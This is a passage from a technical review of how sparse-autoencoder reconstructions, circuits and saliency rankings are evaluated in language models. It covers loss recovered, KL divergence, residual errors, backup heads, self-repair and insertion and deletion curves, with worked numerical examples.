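Compute-equivalent loss doesn't depend on an arbitrary way of breaking the model, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which developers have and outside researchers often lack. It also still measures only average loss. A spliced GPT-4 could match a model trained with a tenth of the compute on this measure and still make quite different mistakes.

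A second alternative is to compare the two models' predictions directly. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can miss a change in the others. Suppose the intact model gives the correct name a probability of 50% and two wrong names 40% and 10%, and that the splice swaps the two wrong names. The loss is 0.69 either way. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, does register the change. Its formula is

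KL divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the intact model's probability for a token and *q* is the spliced model's. In this example it comes to about 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so a token where the splice happens to improve the prediction can't make up for one where it does harm, as can happen with loss. It has no natural upper limit, though, and SAEBench again uses zero ablation to turn it into a score between 0 and 1.

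The splice is worth running because reconstruction error does not always predict its results. It comes close within one family of autoencoders. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the dictionary but kept the number of active features fixed, the increase in loss and the KL divergence both followed the reconstruction error along a smooth curve. But TopK autoencoders damaged the predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error, and the relation did not hold when the researchers changed the number of active features after training. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a case where explained variance rose with scale while the spliced model preserved the original behaviour less well. This happened at middle layers with a fixed number of active features, and explained variance rose because the variance of the activations grew.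 The log recommends loss-based measures as the main criterion for accepting an autoencoder as a safety monitor.

### Behaviour too rare to move the average

All of these measures are averages over tokens, so they barely change when a reconstruction fails only on very rare tokens. Suppose a reconstruction omits a feature that the model needs on only one token in a million, and the loss on that token rises by 10. The probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 22,000, for example from 90% to 0.004%, so the reconstruction no longer reproduces the behaviour. The average loss rises by 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001. In the worked example, it goes from 3.2 to 3.20001, and loss recovered against the zero baseline falls by about 0.0001 percentage points.

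Nobody would notice such a change, and the evaluation may not include the token. If these tokens occur independently, more than a third of million-token samples contain none of them.

Autoencoders trained on real language models miss rare concepts too. O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that could list all the London boroughs. An autoencoder with 34 million features, trained on the model's activations, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request, is a more worrying example for safety. O'Neill and colleagues also cite research in which autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text failed to learn features for refusal, while those trained on chat data learned them.

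A researcher who knows which behaviour matters can measure the loss on text where it occurs, or train an autoencoder on such text, but neither method helps with a behaviour that nobody has thought of. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for two Gemma-2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose autoencoders and recovered more of the loss.

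### Removing the reconstruction and keeping the residual

Instead of discarding the residual, as splicing does, one can discard the reconstruction and run the model on the residual alone. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran both experiments in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model.

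Their sufficiency score is the average logit difference after splicing, divided by the intact average. For the necessity test, they replace each activation *h* with

*h̄* + (*h* − *ĥ*)

where *h̄* is the average activation over the task's prompts and *h* − *ĥ* is the residual. The average contains only what the prompts have in common, so anything the model still knows about the particular names at this point has to come from the residual. If the residual contains nothing useful, performance should fall as far as it does when *h̄* replaces the activation alone. The score measures how close it comes to that:

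necessity score = 1 − |*D*(residual) − *D*(mean)| / |*D*(intact) − *D*(mean)|

*D* is the average logit difference, measured with the average plus the residual, with the average alone, and in the intact model. Suppose the average alone lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding the residual raises it to 0.6. The score is then 1 − 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.9. If adding the residual restored the full 3.3, the score would be 0.

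The necessity test detects a failure that the sufficiency test misses. Suppose an activation stores the right name in two directions, and later layers can read it from either. A dictionary that covers only one direction passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because the residual still contains the other copy. This is the OR arrangement from the first section, but within a single vector.

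A score of 0.8 would be hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary can achieve, so Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for comparison. These use three facts about each prompt: which name appears once, which name appears twice, and which of the two comes first. The feature for "Mary is the name that appears once" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To reconstruct the activation for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they add three features to the overall average: one for Mary appearing once, one for John appearing twice, and one for the unrepeated name coming first.

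They computed these features for the 26 attention heads in the known circuit using 20,000 prompts, and checked them on another 5,000. In each test, they intervened on a whole group of heads with the same function, such as the Name Mover Heads, because changing one head at a time has little effect.

The supervised dictionaries were both sufficient and necessary. Simple autoencoders trained only on prompts from this task also did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not. According to O'Neill and colleagues' summary, performance drops by 10% with task-specific data and by 40% with general data. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the task's own prompts are a better fit for the task. If so, a general-purpose dictionary can leave out much of what the model needs for one narrow, well-studied behaviour.

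Passing both tests is weak evidence about the individual features. In an earlier version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out that the tests require few assumptions, since they don't depend on what anyone thinks the features mean, but that they evaluate only the dictionary as a whole. A bad result shows that the dictionary has failed on the task, but a dictionary can pass without its features separating the concepts involved. The later version gives an extreme example, in which a dictionary with about 100,000 features has one for every combination of two names and their order. Such a dictionary could rebuild almost every activation from a single active feature, and would pass both tests without separating Mary from John. The simple task-trained autoencoders had a milder form of this problem. They passed both tests, but editing their features gave poor control over which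 name the model chose.

### What the residual contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the residual has a good deal of structure, so it can't be dismissed as random noise. They collected about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, ran publicly available autoencoders on them, and tried to predict the residual from the original activation with linear regression.

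Regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder. The whole vector was harder to predict, with between 15% and 72% of the variance explained. Shrinkage could not account for this predictability. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if that were the only problem, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, and it did not.

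Engels and colleagues interpret the predictable part as mostly features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, because a linear formula can detect a feature that adds a fixed direction to the activation. The unpredictable part, which they call nonlinear error, seems to be something else. To compare the two, they trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, so they are at best suggestive evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

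When the dictionary grew and the number of active features was held fixed, the predictable part of the residual in the middle layers shrank, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the residual. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion because their scaling curves fitted much better when they allowed for an error that never goes away. They suggested that activations may contain structure or noise that sparse features cannot capture. The medical autoencoders are consistent with this, since they left a smaller residual and a linear formula could predict less of it.

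The residual also affects what the model does. Engels and colleagues repeated the splice with either the predictable or the nonlinear part of the residual added back, and each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size. Researchers therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise, even though it is the hardest to interpret.

Earlier work suggested that an autoencoder's reconstruction errors might be unusually harmful, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction increased the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. Random changes have fairly little effect on the model because most random directions don't resemble anything that varies in real activations. The autoencoder's errors do resemble such variation,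 so their effect is about what one would expect from a real change in the activation.

Larger autoencoders performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which may be the most relevant result for rare behaviours. A bigger dictionary can thus improve the average while the same tokens remain the worst cases. Researchers can also use a small autoencoder to predict where a large one will perform poorly.

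Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the error. Searching more thoroughly for the best coefficients with the same dictionary cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Predicting the residual from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the model worked a little better, but accounted for only 6 to 10% of the total error.

### Error nodes

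Researchers who trace how features influence one another through many layers often keep the residual as an error node. If they dropped it at every layer, the errors would accumulate and the output would drift from the original model's. Adding the residual back to the reconstruction restores the original activation exactly, since *ĥ* + (*h* − *ĥ*) = *h*.

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. It can also contain error nodes. When the graph uses transcoders, an error node represents the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to produce. Unlike features, which have labels describing what they respond to, error nodes are unlabeled, and the graph does not break them down further.

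Error nodes make the graph match the original model's output on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A dictionary that always outputs zero would match just as well, because its error node would be the entire activation. It is more informative to measure how much of the effect on the output passes through the error nodes, or how well the features perform without them. This share can be large. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which a significant part of some features' effect on the model's performance passed through the residuals and not through other features.

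The match also holds only for the prompt that supplied the residuals. If a researcher changes an early feature, the real model computes new activations in later layers, and the old residuals may no longer fit. A later section covers experiments on replacement models that test whether the features still predict what happens after such a change. For a safety argument, the risk is that part of the mechanism of interest lies in an error node, where the graph shows that something contributes to the output but not what it is.

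### Training autoencoders on the model's output

Squared error is an indirect objective if the aim is to preserve the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues found a case where it led autoencoders to favour one name over another that had a similar effect on the predictions. One attention head in GPT-2 small represents both the single name and the repeated name in the Mary and John task, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the single name are slightly longer. With the best settings, the autoencoders learned a reasonably matching feature for 85% of the single names but only 10% of the repeated ones. When the researchers shortened the vectors for the single names, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated names.

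Braun and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders end to end. During training, they spliced the reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, along with the usual sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stayed fixed. For a given number of active features, the increase in loss was less than 45% of the increase with standard training.

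But the spliced model can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Suppose that the activation at some layer contains "France" and "capital", and that later layers use these to look up "Paris". In principle, an end-to-end autoencoder could learn a feature that responds to this combination and writes "Paris" straight into the activation. The spliced model would then give the correct answer, and loss recovered would be high, even though the autoencoder had done the lookup itself instead of helping to explain how the later layers do it.

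To check for this, Braun and colleagues measured the squared difference between the activations of the spliced and the original model at every later layer. This difference was much larger with end-to-end training than with standard training, even though the outputs were about equally good. They also trained the same kind of autoencoder twice from different random starting values, and the two learned quite different features. It seems that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions.

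Their remedy was to add the squared differences at later layers to the training objective. The table compares three autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, which has a loss of 3.139 when intact:

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the layer itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence of the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
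| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the first. When the model ran on its reconstruction, activations in the later layers were about as close to the original model's as they were with the standard autoencoder. Its features were also similar from one training run to the next. The standard autoencoder's features were stable too in this experiment, but O'Neill and colleagues cite later work in which standard autoencoders learned substantially different features from different starting values. Matching later activations makes a shortcut less likely, since writing "Paris" too early would change them, but it doesn't rule one out.

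Loss recovered is also a weaker test when the autoencoder was trained on the network's output, just as reconstruction error is a weaker test when it was trained on squared error. Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. That is a good argument for the training method, but the evaluator still needs other evidence. The later-layer differences provide it only for an autoencoder that wasn't trained on them.

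In their experiments, the full method took two to three and a half times as long to train. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a version that needs less compute. Karvonen trained autoencoders on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the increase in loss by 20 to 50% and mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training, except with very few active features. He kept squared error in the objective because training on the KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstruction worse, since several paths through the model can lead to the same output.

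Other small corrections had a similar effect. Updating each of the autoencoder's weight matrices by a matrix of rank at most two achieved more than half of the improvement. Combining the corrections brought little further gain, and Karvonen concludes that they all fix the same simple error. This makes loss recovered harder to interpret, since much of the shortfall can disappear without the autoencoder having to learn many new features.

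The lower loss also did not improve the features on every test. On SAEBench's other tests, autoencoders with the simplest activation function got better at matching single features to known concepts and at changing one attribute of a thing, such as a city's location, without changing others. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier by ablating the features responsible for it.

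## Keeping only a circuit and removing it

An autoencoder accounts for the activations at one place in a model, while a circuit consists of heads or neurons in many layers that are supposed to carry out a whole task together. Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for the task by keeping only the circuit, and whether it is necessary by removing it.

### The two scores

Let *F* be the average score on the task, such as the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. *F*(*M*) is the score of the intact model *M*. *F*(*C*) is the score with everything outside the circuit *C* ablated, *F*(*M*∖*C*) the score with the circuit ablated, and *F*(∅) the score with every part ablated. Arora and colleagues compute

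faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

completeness = (*F*(*M*∖*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit alone 3.8 and the rest of the model 0.5. Then faithfulness is 3.6 / 3.8 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.3 / 3.8 = 0.08.

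Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They estimated each neuron's importance on 300 pairs of singular and plural phrases and kept the highest-ranked neurons. They then replaced all the others with their average activations and scored the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores in both directions.

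That number depends on what counts as a part. Circuits made from the neurons inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the entries of the MLP's output vector. Because only neurons count as parts here, all the attention heads keep running in every experiment, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only together with those heads.

### The circuit for the Mary and John task

Both scores derive from the criteria Wang and colleagues set for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran the intact model on 100,000 sentences like the Mary and John one. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

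To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar but carries no information about which name appears twice. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the score. Other ways of ablating give different percentages, as the next section shows. They left all the MLPs running, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads and the MLPs together. Ablating any single MLP other than the first layer's did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together made the task impossible.

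Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they checked whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads. They ablated the three they knew of together, which caused the drop of only 5% mentioned in the first section. They then added to the circuit the eight heads that had the largest direct influence on the output after the ablation. In the intact model, four of these eight behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy the wrong name.

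### Every subset of the circuit

A circuit can reproduce the model's score and still lack a backup, so Wang and colleagues added a stricter criterion, which they also call completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the gap

|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

should be small. Someone who removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should find that both end up with about the same score. If the model holds up better, it contains something useful that the circuit leaves out. Take the OR model from the first section, with a proposed circuit that consists of A alone. With nothing removed, circuit and model both score 1. With *K* = A, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The gap is 1, and the circuit fails.

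A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and then each class of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and found only small gaps. But a greedy algorithm that built *K* step by step to widen the gap found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence). These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

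Completeness has to hold for every subset of the circuit, so one subset that fails refutes it, and ten random subsets that pass are very weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the hardest of their tests.

The criterion still helps in comparing circuits, such as the full circuit and a simpler one without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name. Running alone, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the intact model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looked better on that measure. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit exposed the circuit's weakness, because the model then did far better. Only the greedy search failed to separate the two circuits, since it found large gaps in both.

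The whole model would pass every test so far if someone proposed it as the circuit. Minimality rules this out by requiring each head *v* to contribute something. There must be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit for which

|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|

is large. The set *K* is there because of redundancy. If the circuit for the OR model contains both A and B, removing A changes nothing as long as B is present, but once *K* = B is gone, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0. This is much easier to demonstrate than completeness, since one suitable *K* is enough. All the heads passed, although the bar was only 1% of the original logit difference and the researchers chose *K* to suit each head.

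### How a backup escapes both scores

Arora and colleagues' completeness score covers only one of these subsets, the case where *K* is the entire circuit. *C*∖*K* is then empty, and the gap is the difference between *F*(∅) and *F*(*M*∖*C*), which is the numerator of their score. Their faithfulness score covers the case where *K* is empty, and neither score covers the subsets in between.

Suppose the output requires B and at least one of A and D, and a researcher proposes the circuit {A, B}. In GPT-2 small, A would be the Name Movers, D their backups, and B the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

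| Removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit omits D, yet its scores are perfect, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Removing the whole circuit can't reveal D, because D needs B, which is in the circuit. In general, any circuit that includes one part the task can't do without gets a good score on this simple measure of completeness, whatever else it contains or lacks.

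The near-perfect scores of the 200 neurons therefore show that these neurons are enough and that the others can't replace all of them. The others may still be able to replace some of them.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards robustness. But dropout can't be the only cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers and found that another layer compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair.

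In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text by comparing two numbers. The first is the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. The second is how much this logit changes when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the outputs of later components stay the same, the logit should fall by the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

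Many late-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, the repair could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, where the model did better without the head. Because the repair varies this much, no fixed factor can correct for it.

Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Just before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final activation by a number *S* that is proportional to the activation's length. A head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the activation, so ablating it makes the activation shorter. Dividing by a smaller number *S′* then enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, the logit changes by

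(*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × (change in direct effect)

If the logit is 10, a direct effect of 0.5 disappears entirely, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

Another part of the self-repair comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the logit of whatever name the Name Movers are promoting. When the Name Movers are removed, these heads lower the correct name's logit less, which offsets some of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to them.

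Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general comes from some later components opposing a part all the time, in proportion to its signal. On their account, ablating the part removes the signal they were opposing, and nothing new switches on.

They tested this by turning the signal down gradually. The task was to judge statements true or false, and in each of four language models one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values on a scale *λ*, where 1 is the normal value, −1 the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 the midpoint. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then rise. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line,

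contribution = own + *γλ*

with a negative slope *γ*. If own = 1 and *γ* = −2, the component lowers the right answer's score by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 1 at *λ* = 0. An experimenter who sees only these two points would take it for a backup that had just switched on.

Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* predicted the responses at two values in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach were counterweights, but the other three didn't fit. These results favour the straight line over the switch, at least for the components tested. But the 81 were selected because their weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the share of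 counterweights among them can't be used to estimate the share in models generally.

The behaviour survives removal in both cases, but the removal test is misleading in different ways. If a counterweight normally cancels half of what a head contributes, the small drop after removal correctly measures the head's net contribution and understates only what the head itself writes. If a dormant backup compensates, the small drop reflects a second mechanism that does little in the intact model. The size of the drop also depends on how much signal the ablation removes, because zeros, averages and borrowed activations fall at different points on the *λ* scale, and those points can change from prompt to prompt.

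### Looking for backups after removal

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the three Name Movers, replacing their outputs with zeros, and found that the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. The original study used averages instead of zeros and found a 5% drop. Ablating the Name Movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each head alone.

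Searches that disturb one part at a time miss redundant parts, as Chen and colleagues showed for OR gates. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score computed from these quantities can tell them apart. They therefore measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the known parts, and rank candidates by how much the effect grew.

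With the Name Movers as the known parts, this ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best ranking based on the intact model did so 67% of the time. To test whether breaking the model in any way would make the same heads look important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal does about as much damage as removing the Name Movers. With these sets as the known parts, the ranking placed a backup above another head only 40% of the time, no better than guessing.

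Adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit cut the incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap. The method could miss backups partly because it still ablates candidates one at a time. It would miss two backups that can replace each other, since removing either one alone changes nothing even after the known parts are gone.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether four language models predict a word for a person or a thing after phrases such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between components. Restoring 85% of the effect took between about 2% and 13% of all edges, depending on the model. Destroying it took far fewer, since ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought the score below 0.1 in every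 model. Ablating other groups of 20 edges did no comparable damage.

They then deleted the circuit, ran the same discovery method on what was left, and found no strong replacement. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit, but weaker evidence against redundancy spread thinly over many edges, because a method designed to find a small set of strong edges would probably miss it.

### Damage that is not specific to the task

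Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is, but removal can also exaggerate a part's role in a particular task. For example, ablating the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words in a model's input, would destroy performance on the Mary and John task and every other task. The embeddings would then have a completeness of 0 in Arora and colleagues' sense, which is a perfect score, even though they have no particular connection to names.

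The MLP in the first layer is a more realistic case. It was the only MLP that GPT-2 small needed for the Mary and John task. In the four models that Punzo and colleagues studied, it is consistently among the most important components, yet it contributes little directly to the choice between a person and a thing. They conclude that it prepares information for later layers. It may be necessary for this task mainly because the model needs it to process words at all.

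Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for cases where removing a head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by 0.8. The extra 0.3 might arise because later components depend on the head's information, in which case the head really is that important. It might also arise because those components are receiving an input unlike any in training and producing meaningless output.

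The drop alone can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the effect of the same ablation on unrelated tasks would help. So would comparing it with other ablations that do equal damage overall, as Gong and colleagues did to check their ranking. The replacement value also matters. Punzo and colleagues swap activations between sentences that differ in a single verb, which should do less general damage than replacing them with zeros.

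### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method of searching for circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 for the sparsest models), so that each neuron has only a few connections.

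One study used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of parts that could keep the loss at 0.15 with every other part fixed at its average. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections.

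The low loss is weak evidence on its own, because the algorithm chose the parts to achieve it, and the researchers also rescaled each circuit's final logits to improve the fit. Removing the circuit is a more informative test, since the search did not optimise for it. When the researchers ablated only the circuit's few parts, the model did much worse on the task. It is harder to judge whether this damage is specific to the task, because the four main components for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only nine of them. Ablating these components also disrupts whatever the other 32 connections do.

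Predictions about new inputs add a different kind of evidence. One of the circuits computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the intact model to write too few closing brackets, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues had made a similar prediction for GPT-2 small, whose circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice. They repeated the right name too, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing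 the circuit. But a wrong account of how the parts work could pass both the keeping and the removing test, and would be less likely to predict a failure like this.

Gao and colleagues don't consider their tests conclusive. In early experiments, their circuits performed much worse when the ablated parts took values from other pieces of code instead of an average. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them to match the leading models.

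### Which connections count as kept

When a circuit consists of connections, the experimenter must decide how to treat a component with connections both inside and outside the circuit. Evaluations often keep all of its outgoing connections, which can overstate how well the circuit performs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a task of copying from earlier in the text, where after "A B C D" and later "A B C" the model should write "D". Keeping every outgoing connection raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections that the discovery method had selected.

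Researchers extracted 75 circuits for this task from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but further tests suggest that these differences did not reflect specialisation. Connections found only with one kind of token also worked on the other, and the core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small models that did use two different mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the two.

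A circuit that passes a sufficiency test may be one of many that would pass. When connections are redundant, the discovery method can keep one and drop another, and a small change in the input can change which one it keeps. So when researchers compare circuits before and after further training, two different lists of connections may describe the same mechanism.

### Removing a single feature

Dictionary features are even smaller than heads, and most removal experiments ablate many of them together. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed them one at a time. They chose features tied to a single word because removing one has a clear expected effect, which is that the word's logit should fall. Wherever the feature was active, they subtracted its direction times its coefficient from the activation and left everything else unchanged,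 including the residual.

Cho and colleagues ran this test on 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder in five language models. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. They had picked features whose directions resemble the word's own embedding, but that resemblance does not seem to fully explain the result. In eight of nine comparisons, removing the single-word features lowered the logit more than removing other directions equally similar to the embedding.

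But most of the effects are small. Removing features for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, lowered the word's logit by 0.06 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a much larger average effect, 0.52. "Necessary" here means that removing a feature does more damage than a control, not that the model can't produce the word without it.

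Redundancy within a single activation partly explains this. Immediately after the removal, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the altered activation, a technique called the logit lens, and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its old value. It did for 96 to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Llama models, and for 62 to 71% with most of the autoencoders for Gemma models. In these cases, the rest of the activation, whether other features or the residual, already contained enough information about the word. No later layer had run, so the effect isn't the kind of self-repair found in attention heads.

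The gap between the collections could come from the language models as much as from the autoencoders. But two families of autoencoder trained on the same Gemma models also gave different results for the same words, so whether a feature is necessary depends partly on the autoencoder it comes from.

The result of a removal test also depends on where in the model one measures the damage. In the Gemma models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, removing a feature in a late layer usually lowered the word's final logit far more than removing one in an early layer, but the early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed. Measuring only the final logit would therefore make the early features look unimportant.

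## Insertion and deletion curves, and what replaces the removed part

A test of a circuit scores one fixed set of parts. Many methods produce a ranking instead, and the set they select depends on the cut-off. Researchers who work on saliency methods, which rank the parts of an input by their importance to a prediction, test many cut-offs and plot the results as a curve. They have also argued for years about what should replace a removed pixel or word. Anyone who ablates a head or a feature also has to choose a replacement.

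### Two curves from one ranking

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.9, and a saliency method has ranked the pixels by importance. To draw the deletion curve, an experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value such as black, reruns the model and records the probability of "dog", then repeats this with the next batch of pixels until none of the photograph remains. Each step tests whether the pixels removed so far are necessary for the prediction, and with a good ranking the probability falls quickly.

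For the insertion curve, the experimenter starts from an empty image and restores the pixels from the top of the ranking down. With a good ranking the probability rises quickly, because the first few pixels are nearly sufficient. An example with only four features shows how the scores work:

| Features removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: output | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
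| Insertion: output | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. Each step is a quarter of the axis, and the area of each strip is its width times the average of the heights at its two ends:

deletion area = ¼ × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1/2) = 0.375

insertion area = ¼ × (0.1/2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.9/2) ≈ 0.69

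A low deletion area and a high insertion area are good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which here is 0.31. If the output stays between 0.1 and 0.9, each area must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the best possible score is 0.6. Another model or image would have different end points and a different range, which makes raw areas hard to compare across models.

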